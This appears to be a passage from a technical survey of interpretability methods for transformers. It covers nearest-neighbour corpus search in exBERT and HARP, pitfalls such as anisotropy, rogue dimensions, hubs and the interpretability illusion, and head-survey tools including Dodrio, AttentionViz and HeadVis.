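The longest exBERT example reuses the sentence about a girl who runs to a pub "to escape the din of her city". Hoover and colleagues replaced "escape" with BERT's mask token and searched the corpus from that position at each layer. The mask token's starting vector contains no information about the missing word, so if the search finds verbs, BERT must have derived the part of speech from the rest of the sentence.

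In the first layers, the matches were mostly punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". These are among the most common tokens in English, which suggests that the embedding didn't yet contain anything specific about the missing word. In the 2019 version of the experiment, some verbs appeared at layer 5, and most matches were verbs at layer 6. In later layers, the matches briefly shifted towards prepositions. By the final layer they were verbs again, and BERT's predictions for the missing word included "pass", "see", "hear" and "breathe".

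Searching by head found verbs at an earlier layer than searching by embedding. At layer 5, a search with all 12 heads returned mostly verbs, while the embedding search had returned only a few. In 18 of the 50 matches, the token receiving the most attention was a direct object, as "din" is in the original sentence.

Hoover and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible for direct objects. No single head seemed to detect them. The researchers selected the six heads that attended most to "din", but the matches for that group mostly attended to objects of prepositions. Heads 6 and 9 together did pick out direct objects, though they sometimes picked out determiners instead. The group chosen from the attention view of "din" was wrong, and only the corpus search showed this.

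One likely reason head search separates contexts at earlier layers than embedding search is that the embedding still contains the mask token's own vector and everything previous layers added, while the head-output vector contains only what the current layer's heads add. Suppose the embeddings at two positions share a component of 10, and the heads add 2 in another dimension at one position and −2 at the other. The embeddings are then (10, 2) and (10, −2), with a cosine similarity of 0.92, so embedding search would still rate the positions as similar. The head outputs have a cosine similarity of −1, so head search would separate them.

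The head search can't show whether BERT has already identified the missing word as a verb at layer 5. The matched verbs in the corpus aren't masked, so they are part of the model's input. A match means that the heads collected similar information at both positions, perhaps a "to" before and an object after. A later layer could use these surroundings to work out that the missing word is a verb.

### Layer 6 or layer 9

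A year later, Hoover and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a different answer for the embedding.

| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | BERT-base | BERT-base, case-sensitive |
| Reference corpus | *Wizard of Oz* | *Wizard of Oz* |
| Numbering | Layers and heads start at 0 | Heads start at 1 |
| Embedding search at layer 6 | Confidently a verb | Not related to verbs |
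| Embedding search at layer 9 | Verb, within a stretch that leaned at times towards prepositions | Confidently a verb |
| Head search | Verbs at layer 5 | Verbs well before the embedding |

A difference in layer numbering explains at most part of the gap. If the 2020 version also counts layers from 1, the old layer 6 becomes layer 7, which is still two layers short of 9.

A difference in models is a better explanation. BERT-base comes in case-sensitive and case-insensitive versions with different weights, and the 2019 paper doesn't specify which one it used. The heads also differ between the two papers. In 2019, head 5-6 (head 6 of layer 5) attended to auxiliaries, which is how spaCy labels the "to" in "to escape", and head 5-3 attended to the main verb of the sentence. In 2020, head 5-3 attended to auxiliaries. Shifting the numbers by one doesn't turn 5-6 into 5-3, so the two papers probably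 used different weights.

In both papers, a person also decided whether a search had found a verb by looking at a histogram of 50 labels and judging, without a fixed rule, whether verbs dominated. Running both versions of BERT on the same corpus and reporting the number of verbs at each layer would answer most of the question. Until someone does that, the order in which the searches find verbs is more reliable than the layer numbers, since in both papers the head search found verbs at an earlier layer than the embedding search did.

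### Starting from a component instead

Most current tools for looking at examples work in the opposite direction, starting from one component of the model and listing the texts that activate it most. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Neuronpedia, a public website, does this for features. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that ideally stands for one recognisable property. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits each vector into a few active features out of many thousands. For each feature, Neuronpedia shows text samples at several activation levels and a short description written by a language model.

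Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia's data for Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The samples come from 36,864 segments of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Keeping every embedding for that text, as exBERT does, would take about 565 GB at 2 bytes per entry (each token has 2,304 entries in each of 26 layers). A dashboard can discard the embeddings once it has chosen its samples.

The two approaches suit different questions. A dashboard works well for someone who has found an interesting feature and wants to know what it responds to. Someone puzzled by one word in a sentence has no feature to start with. They could look up every feature active at that word, but would then have to read a separate list of texts for each. Li and colleagues consider this manual checking a serious bottleneck, even with automatic descriptions.

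A search from the input gives one list for the whole vector and doesn't need an SAE. The drawback is that a match may be similar in grammar, topic, position or several of these at once, and the list doesn't separate them. exBERT's labels help with grammar but not with topic. (Attention heads need their own kind of dashboard, since a head acts on pairs of tokens.)

### A search agent for a larger model

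*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) applied input-based search to Gemma-2-9B. The experiments used a single layer and stored 26 million embeddings from about 3,900 documents, each embedding with up to 64 tokens of text on either side. The model's vectors have 3,584 entries, so at 2 bytes per entry, one layer takes up about 186 GB. Storing all 42 layers would take almost 8 TB.

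The HARP method changes the search in two main ways. It subtracts the average of all stored embeddings from each vector, because the part that all embeddings share otherwise makes unrelated texts look similar. It also removes from each query the directions in which the stored embeddings vary most, since these mostly reflect generic differences rather than content. HARP can optionally skip matches on punctuation and common function words. exBERT has none of these corrections, and the early matches for "escape" were the kind of token that this option removes.

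HARP also deals with the problem of mixed lists. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the retrieved passages and proposes a theme. It then averages the embeddings of passages that fit the theme, scales the average to length one, and removes that direction $u$ from the query vector $a$:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the component of $a = (3, 4)$ along $u = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The next search uses this remainder and can find a second theme that the first one had hidden. For one vector from a text about music, successive searches found song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits. GPT-4o-mini doesn't receive the original text, so it has to base its proposals on the retrieved passages.

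Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on summaries of US congressional bills and on Wikipedia paragraphs. They averaged the embeddings over each passage and asked for five main concepts. HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the passages' content as an SAE and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about embeddings. They conclude that such trained methods don't yet reveal more than a search of stored examples can.

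The result for the bills needs some caution because HARP got help that the SAE and the oracle didn't. The first corpus contained very little legal text, and HARP did badly until the researchers added legal documents, though these didn't overlap with the test set. A user can fill a gap in a search index this way, whereas a trained method needs retraining. But a search can easily fail when the corpus doesn't cover the subject, because it always returns its nearest matches, even if they are far away. The corpus in the "escape" example was one children's novel, which has plenty of verbs but covers only a small part of what a modern model might represent.

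HARP's success also depends on GPT-4o-mini reading the passages and on repeatedly removing themes, so it isn't evidence that a single list of 50 neighbours would work as well.

### Labels other than grammar

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) labelled each stored vector by the type of training document it came from, rather than by grammar. They studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, and found that its answers to maths problems improved sharply when they made it begin with a paragraph break and "Okay". They then looked up the stored vectors nearest to those from its answers. After the most effective openings, more of these neighbours came from worked-out reasoning examples in the training data.

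Accuracy also depended on where "Okay" was inserted. It was 69–71% with the word in the first or second paragraph of an answer, 23–30% with it in paragraphs three to six, and 38% without it. Every insertion initially made the vectors more similar to reasoning examples, but only the early insertions kept them similar over the next 128 tokens.

Similar vectors don't prove that those documents caused the behaviour, so Wang and colleagues tested the link between openings and training data separately. They replaced every "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data and retrained the model on it. Making the model begin with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% with the original data. This retraining experiment supports the causal claim, while the neighbour search describes how the model's vectors changed.

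### When the corpus has no good match

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a corpus of 10 million tokens for the closest match to each of a set of embeddings from Qwen3.6-27B. The average cosine similarity, after subtracting the corpus average, was 0.60. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to write new text that would produce a given embedding. Its first attempts averaged 0.80, and the best of 64 attempts averaged 0.87.

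Doubling the corpus raised the search score by only about 0.025. If that trend continued, going from 0.60 to 0.80 would take eight doublings, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

But text with a higher score isn't always more useful. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also asked a language model to describe SAE features from generated examples and from corpus passages, and the descriptions based on corpus passages were better. The generated examples were less varied, which may make it harder to see how general a feature is.

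## Checking whether the matched contexts mean anything

A search always returns its 50 matches, and people are good at finding something 50 sentences have in common. The pattern they find may come from the corpus, the similarity measure or the person reading the list rather than from the model.

### How many matches chance would produce

When Hoover and colleagues searched from the masked word "escape" with all the heads of layer 5, 18 of the 50 matches attended most to a direct object. Whether 18 is a lot depends on how often tokens in the corpus attend most to a direct object anyway, and the paper gives no such rate. Suppose it is 10%. The expected number of matches is then:

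$$50 \times 0.10 = 5$$

If the matches were independent, the probability of getting 18 or more by chance would be:

$$P(X \ge 18) = \sum_{x=18}^{50} \binom{50}{x}\, 0.1^{x}\, 0.9^{50-x} \approx 0.00000076$$

That is less than one in a million, but the answer changes quickly with the assumed rate.

| Assumed base rate | Expected matches | Chance of 18 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | Less than 1 in a million |
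| 20% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 15 | 22% |

The right base rate could well be above 10%. Most of the matches were verbs, which have direct objects much more often than commas or prepositions do, so a fair comparison would use random verbs from the corpus rather than random tokens. If 30% of random verbs attend most to a direct object, the 18 matches show almost nothing except that the search returned verbs. A script could draw 50 random verbs from exBERT's corpus files a thousand times and count how many in each draw attend most to a direct object.

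The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent. Novels repeat phrases, and near-identical sentences produce near-identical vectors, so if one copy is a match, the others probably are too. If the 50 matches are ten groups of five near-copies, eighteen direct objects amount to only three or four groups out of ten. At a base rate of 10%, chance would give one group on average, three or more groups 7% of the time, and four or more 1.3% of the time. Counting each repeated phrase once removes most of this problem.

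Running many searches produces false patterns too. If each of the 4,095 possible selections of heads in a layer had a 1% chance of showing some pattern by luck, about 41 would show one. Hoover and colleagues settled on heads 6 and 9 for direct objects after trying other selections, so that pair needs to be tested on sentences that weren't used to choose it.

### When one dimension decides the similarity

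The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) share only a large first entry. Their dot product is 100 and each has length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first entry they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.

Contextual embeddings are often anisotropic, meaning that their vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

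Similarity scores in an anisotropic layer are easy to misread. If random pairs of words average 0.99, two uses of a word that score 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from each score. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't improve the matches, because their order stays the same.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the crowding to between one and five "rogue" dimensions out of 768. They compared the similarities of 500,000 random token pairs before and after removing the dimensions that contributed most. After they removed one dimension in BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one dimension and 23% after removing three. Early layers didn't have this problem, so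 exBERT searches in BERT's last layers are probably less trustworthy than searches in its early layers.

The rogue dimensions mostly reacted to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A search from the first word of a sentence will tend to return other first words, whatever they mean. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and measured the change in the models' predictions. In the last layer of GPT-2, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had very little effect on the predictions, so a list of neighbours can depend mainly on dimensions the model hardly uses. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

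A large dimension distorts the ranking much more if its value varies between vectors. When every stored vector has a 10 in its first entry, all the scores rise together and the order changes little. Suppose instead that the first entry varies between 2 and 10, and the query is (10, 1, 0). Candidate A, (2, 1, 0), matches the query on both small entries, while candidate B, (10, 0, 1), matches on neither.

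| Similarity to the query | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| After subtracting the average vector | −0.94 | 0.94 |
| After standardising | 0.33 | −0.33 |

B wins on the original vectors because of the first entry alone. Subtracting the average, here (6, 0.5, 0.5), doesn't help, because the first entry still varies far more than the others. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, here 4, 0.5 and 0.5:

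$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The query becomes (1, 1, −1), A becomes (−1, 1, −1) and B becomes (1, −1, 1). Each dimension now has the same influence, and A ranks first.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the correction against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising brought the models' similarity scores closer to the ratings in nearly every layer, except in early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most. To use this in exBERT, a developer would compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each layer from the corpus, standardise the stored vectors, rebuild the index and standardise each query with the same values. However, standardising also magnifies dimensions that barely vary and may contain mostly noise.

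### Dominant dimensions in newer models

Vectors in newer models are at least as similar to one another. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3, in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. In the six models they report in most detail, random vectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.86 and 0.99.

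Neighbour searches still worked surprisingly well. One measure in the study was how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity came from other languages. It predicted how well a model trained on an English task would do the task in other languages, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Subtracting the average vector changed the measure by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that constant shifts had little effect on it. But an overall score can stay the same while individual neighbours change, and subtracting the average doesn't test the effect of dimensions that vary a lot.

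Parupudi (2026) tested for that in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, using sentence embeddings from 19 models. On ten of them, cosine similarity was as good as any of the 18 alternatives. On the other nine, which included GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, other measures agreed better with human labels. The best single alternative replaces each entry of a vector with its rank, so how far the largest entry exceeds the others makes no difference.

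The two groups differed in how much of the total variance was in one dimension, and Parupudi set the threshold at 1%. In GPT-2, a single dimension held 41%. On the nine crowded models, removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine similarity's average correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the alternatives' advantage by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%. HARP's correction to its search queries works much like removing the top directions. On the ten well-spread models, though, removing the top directions made cosine similarity slightly worse, because those directions contained useful information.

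The average similarity of random pairs is a less reliable warning sign. The average is 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, but the model's neighbours were still informative about languages. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.997 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B, whose pattern of similarities between emotions hardly correlated with that of any other model (0.17 to 0.25). The instruction-tuned version's average is only slightly lower, at 0.982, but its correlations with most other models were between 0.53 and 0.63. It is better to also calculate the largest dimension's share of the variance, which takes one pass over the stored vectors.

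### Hubs

Another problem is that the same few passages can turn up for unrelated queries because their vectors are hubs. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, define $N_k(x)$ as the number of points that have the vector $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. With $k = 10$, they call a vector a hub if this number is at least 100.

Hubs arise because distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. In Nielsen and colleagues' example of random points with 300 entries each, most distances are around 25 and none are below 20. When all the candidates are almost equally far from a query, a vector slightly closer to the centre of the data is the nearest neighbour of many points without being usefully similar to any of them. Cosine similarity ranks neighbours in the same order as the distance between vectors scaled to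 length one, so it has the same weakness. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that hubs become more extreme as dimensions are added.

Nielsen and colleagues found hubs of this kind in five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when they compared the models' internal vectors with one another, as exBERT does. They advise against making such comparisons without correcting for hubs. But some hubs are harmless. When a model compares its current vector with the vocabulary to predict the next token, frequent tokens such as "the" and the comma are hubs because they are often likely to come next. On one dataset, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it wasn't.

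A user can find hubs by running many unrelated searches. With an index of 50,000 tokens, 1,000 random queries that return 50 matches each produce 50,000 matches, so each stored token appears once on average. A token that appears in 40 of the lists is a hub, and finding it in one more list is little evidence of a meaningful match. For comparison, *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, measured hubs in several sets of image embeddings. Even in the least affected set, the top 1% of points appeared more than four times as often as average, and 10% of points never appeared at all.

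Among the corrections that Nielsen and colleagues list is cross-domain similarity local scaling. It lowers the score of any vector that is close to everything:

$$\text{score}(q, c) = 2\cos(q, c) - r(q) - r(c)$$

Here $r$ is a vector's average cosine similarity to its own nearest neighbours. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and an $r$ of 0.78, while another token has a similarity of 0.76 and an $r$ of 0.60. If we leave out $r(q)$, which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.82 and the other token scores 0.92, so the hub drops to second place.

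### A pattern that changes with the corpus

Even a list with no hubs or rogue dimensions can mislead if it comes from only one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer vector for the special token at the start of the input. They chose one entry of the vector, which they call a neuron, and read the ten sentences from each dataset where its value was highest.

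For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the top sentences from the novels, characters took objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have formed a confident but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top-ranked or random sentences. Some of the top-ranked sets came from random directions, which mix all 768 entries in arbitrary proportions.

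| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the 2021 paper gives no confidence intervals. For samples of this size, the 95% intervals are roughly 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. The top-ranked sets clearly contain more patterns than the sets of random sentences. But a convincing pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is special, because random directions produce them just as often.

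Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each dataset covers its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction differ between datasets. A simple classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, and the sentences at the far end of any direction are often close enough to resemble one another. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6.

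BERT does have some directions that keep their meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. It did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% of pairs in all four datasets, still far more than chance would give.

exBERT looks for the neighbours of a point instead of the extremes of a direction, and it uses vectors for individual tokens, so these percentages don't carry over. The second cause does. If a model places similar contexts together, almost any token will have neighbours that resemble one another, and a coherent list is what a user should expect whether or not their hypothesis is right.

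Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on other datasets. Hoover and colleagues used *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* for a head that attends to auxiliaries, and part of Wikipedia for one that links prepositions to their objects, but they don't report either pattern in both corpora. Searching one corpus of mixed sources is a weaker check. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but nearly all of them could still have come from one part. Searching the parts separately would show whether the pattern holds in each.

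### Fifty neighbours of one token

Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that exBERT summarises a small number of neighbours for one token at a time, and that these may not show how a head or an embedding behaves in general. Correcting the similarity measure cannot remove this limit. In a corpus of 50,000 tokens, 50 matches are 0.1% of the text, and the search picked them because they resemble the query. The search from "of", for example, returned only prepositions. The same head could behave differently at verbs, and this search would not show it.

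They reply that exBERT is for forming hypotheses quickly and narrowing them down, and that researchers can later test the surviving hypotheses with statistics on a larger scale. This division of work is reasonable, and the search has already helped reject ideas, such as the first group of heads proposed for direct objects. But the second step is easy to skip. For direct objects, the 2019 paper cites the study by Clark and colleagues, which found the relation most strongly in a layer 8 head, but it gives no such statistics for its own pair of heads in layer 5.

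Reading further down the list helps a little. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a language model wrote better descriptions of SAE features when it was given examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest ones. An exBERT user could likewise read some matches ranked around 500 or 5,000 to see where the pattern stops.

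A proper test starts with a written rule, such as "heads 6 and 9 of layer 5 attend from a verb to its direct object". The researcher then takes 200 new sentences with a labelled verb and object, chosen without using similarity, and counts how often the object gets the most attention. If that happens in 120 sentences, the rate is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The researcher should also test a simpler rule on the same sentences, such as "attend to the word two places after the verb". If that rule also picks the object 60% of the time, the heads may only be tracking position.

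### A short checklist

1. Repeat the search in a second corpus of a different kind, and drop any description that fits only one of them.
2. Count the same labels for random tokens with the same part of speech as the matches, after removing near-duplicate sentences.
3. Standardise the vectors, search again and discount any hubs. If most of the 50 matches change, the original list depended on a few dimensions or on hubs.
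4. Write the hypothesis down as a rule and test it on sentences that the search didn't select.

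## Surveying every head over a large dataset

exBERT's search starts from one word in one sentence, whereas a survey starts from the heads. It scores every head in a model over many texts, so that a researcher can pick out the unusual ones and then read a broad sample of the passages where each is active.

### Dodrio's grid of heads

*DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) is a tool that draws BERT's 144 heads as a grid of circles. A circle is red if the head's attention follows the sentiment of words, blue if it follows grammar, and pale if it follows neither. More important heads have larger circles.

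For sentiment, Dodrio adds up the attention each token receives from a head and takes the cosine similarity between these totals and the tokens' sentiment scores. For grammar, it finds the token that each token attends to most and checks whether a labelled grammatical relation links the two. It calculates the head's accuracy separately for each type of relation and keeps the highest. This method can overrate heads that only track position. In English, "the" often stands directly before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next token can appear to link determiners to nouns.

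The size of each circle represents the head's largest attention weight in each text, averaged over the texts. Sinks make this measure unreliable, because an almost inactive head that puts 0.98 of its attention on a sink gets a score near 1. When Wang and colleagues loaded DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, all the circles were large and nearly the same size, which they took to mean that all its heads are important. A model with a strong sink in every head would produce the same picture. Dodrio's alternative measure, which uses the gradients of the attention weights, would be a useful check.

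### A joint map of queries and keys

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the query and key vectors that produce the attention weights. For each head, it collects the queries and keys of all the tokens in 200 sentences, about 10,000 vectors, and reduces them from 64 dimensions to two or three. The aim is to place each query close to the keys with which it has high attention scores.

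On the original vectors this often fails, because the queries and keys form two separate clouds. AttentionViz makes two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. It adds the same vector $v$ to every key, which moves the centre of the keys onto the centre of the queries:

$$q_i \cdot (k_j + v) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot v$$

The extra term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. In the three-token example, adding (4, 0, 0, 0) to each key raises the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 3 and 2, but the weights stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

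AttentionViz also multiplies every query by a number $c$ and divides every key by it:

$$(c\,q_i) \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{c}\,k_j\right) = q_i \cdot k_j$$

It chooses the $c$ that makes distance match the dot product best, giving extra weight to nearby pairs. This matters most for GPT-2, whose queries are on average 4.59 units shorter than its keys. In BERT, the average gap is 0.41.

After these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. Flattening the vectors to two dimensions distorts the distances further. The map also mixes sentences, so a query may lie next to a key from another text, which it can never attend to. For GPT-2, a query may also lie next to a key from later in its own sentence, which the mask prevents it from attending to.

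Some shapes on the map correspond to familiar attention patterns. A spiral or a scatter of small clumps usually means that the head attends by position, and heavy overlap between queries and keys means that tokens attend to themselves or to copies of themselves. Head 9 of layer 3 in BERT forms a spiral and attends to the next token. Dodrio's paper describes a head with the same number as attending to nouns and related words. The two papers may use different versions of BERT or number the heads differently, but a next-token head could easily seem to attend to nouns and related words in a few sentences.

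Four experts tried AttentionViz. They liked seeing all the heads at once, and two noticed without prompting that many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token. None could explain the gap between query and key lengths. Three spotted the spirals and wondered how much of the structure came from position alone. A researcher could test this by removing the position vectors. One expert asked how far to trust the shapes, since the projection methods distort the data, and another worried that showing every head and feature might overwhelm users. Like BertViz, AttentionViz leaves out the value vectors.

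### Scanning a dataset with HeadVis

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, also plots queries and keys from many texts. Luger and colleagues added the heads' outputs, a set of metrics and passages sampled from the dataset. A program scans the dataset once and saves the results, which the user then browses on a web page.

The user begins with a scatter plot in which each point is a head and each axis is a metric of the user's choice. Heads at the extremes are often the easiest to interpret. The previous-token score is the average weight that a head gives to the token just before:

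$$\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=2}^{N} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. The *transformer_lens.head_detector* module in TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying transformers, takes a more general approach and compares a head's attention pattern with a template the user supplies.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention from position $i$:

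$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

| Attention weights | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

A head with low entropy isn't necessarily interesting, since the last row's attention could be concentrated on a sink. Entropy also tends to grow with the length of the text (the maximum for 1,000 tokens is 6.9 nats), so comparisons between heads are only fair on texts of similar length.

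HeadVis then sorts the texts by the head's largest attention weight and samples from each tenth, from decile 10 (the highest) down to decile 1. The lower deciles show where a pattern weakens or stops, and reading only the top decile risks the interpretability illusion. HeadVis ignores attention to the first position when finding the largest weight. In a GPT-style model, the first token always attends to itself with a weight of 1, so including that weight would give every text the same maximum. Ignoring the first position also keeps attention sinks from determining the order.

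To save space, HeadVis stores only the largest weights in each row, or only those above a threshold. In a text of 256 tokens, a GPT-style head has 32,896 unmasked weights, and keeping up to eight per row reduces this to about 2,000. A threshold can discard all the weights of a head that spreads its attention widely. For example, if the head gives 200 tokens a weight of 0.005 each, a threshold of 0.01 removes the whole row.

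The last view uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. HeadVis takes the token pairs where the head's output is largest and plots three sets of vectors: the queries, the keys and what the head copies from one position to the other. For a pair $(i, j)$, the copied vector is:

$$o_{ij} = A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Choosing pairs by output length should also exclude most attention sinks with short value vectors. If the points in the PCA plot form separate clusters, the head may have several behaviours. Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses rather than test them, because the directions with the most variance may not affect the attention scores, and clusters may separate only in directions the plot leaves out.

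### Finding induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about the first "Harry" to the position of "Potter". At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches keys that carry this information, so the head attends to "Potter" and copies it as the prediction for the next token.

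HeadVis's induction score is a head's average attention weight over all pairs where the attended token comes right after an earlier copy of the current token. In "the cat sat the cat", these pairs run from the second "the" to the first "cat", and from the second "cat" to "sat". If a head gives these 0.8 and 0.6, its score is 0.7. An older version of the measure used random strings repeated twice, but HeadVis uses ordinary text.

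In ordinary text, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared four times, a head may divide its attention equally among the four copies of "Potter". Its score then averages only 0.25 over those pairs, even though it predicts the next token well. The score is therefore more useful for ranking heads than as a success rate.

The score also counts only identical tokens, so it can rank heads that match more loosely too low. Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copied literally, while some in middle layers matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings, working in parallel. Disabling the token heads in Llama-2-7b made the model paraphrase text it would otherwise have copied, for example writing "times" for "cases".

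### What the public can use

The public release of HeadVis contains the web interface, a specification of the data it needs, and two unfinished programs, one for scanning a dataset and one for live calculations. Users have to fill in the parts that depend on their own model, and Luger and colleagues suggest having Claude write them. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code.

According to the paper, the release leaves out two features of the internal version: typing in a new sentence, and ranking all the heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The code's documentation does describe a placeholder for new sentences, but the user has to write the underlying function. Splitting an attention score into features (QK attribution) also requires a trained sparse autoencoder or a similar dictionary of features.

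Neuronpedia removed most of this work for many open models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June 2026 that the site had HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, with downloadable data. A finder, such as the one on Neuronpedia's page for Llama 3.3 70B, lists the top heads by induction score, previous-token score, entropy or self-attention. Lin and Chanin used the finder to identify an induction head among the 192 heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B. They showed that, in a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attends from each token of the name to the token that followed its previous occurrence.

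All of these pages use the same dataset, a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. A description of a head that fits this dataset still needs to be checked on other kinds of text.

### The line-width head

Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found heads that help the model to decide where to break a line by calculating the line's width. Once Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads over a whole dataset, they found three behaviours:

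| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Line breaks | A line break | An earlier line break |

Three behaviours accounted for most of the passages that Luger and colleagues read, but earlier work had described only the one at line breaks. To check whether the head treated the three differently, they labelled token pairs with fixed rules, such as "1" followed immediately by a three-digit number, and coloured the PCA plots by label. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. PCA didn't use the labels, so this is fairly good evidence that the head has three distinct behaviours.

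The description of the first behaviour still covered too many years. Luger and colleagues put each year from 1000 to 1999 into a fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They give no reason for the cut-off. The tokeniser splits all these years in the same way, and both the attention patterns and the QK attributions had suggested that the head handled every year up to 1999.

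Browsing missed this because someone who reads passages with strong attention sees only the years that work, and sees no sign that 1987 is missing. Even checking 50 years chosen at random would miss all 13 exceptions about half the time. Testing all 1,000 years takes only 1,000 short runs of the model, so when a behaviour has few possible inputs, there is little reason not to test every one.

### Discovering patterns automatically

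A person can read passages for a few dozen heads, but not for thousands. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as images and trained a vision model to describe them. They took the patterns from three StarCoder2 code-generation models, which have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and between 720 and 1,920 heads each.

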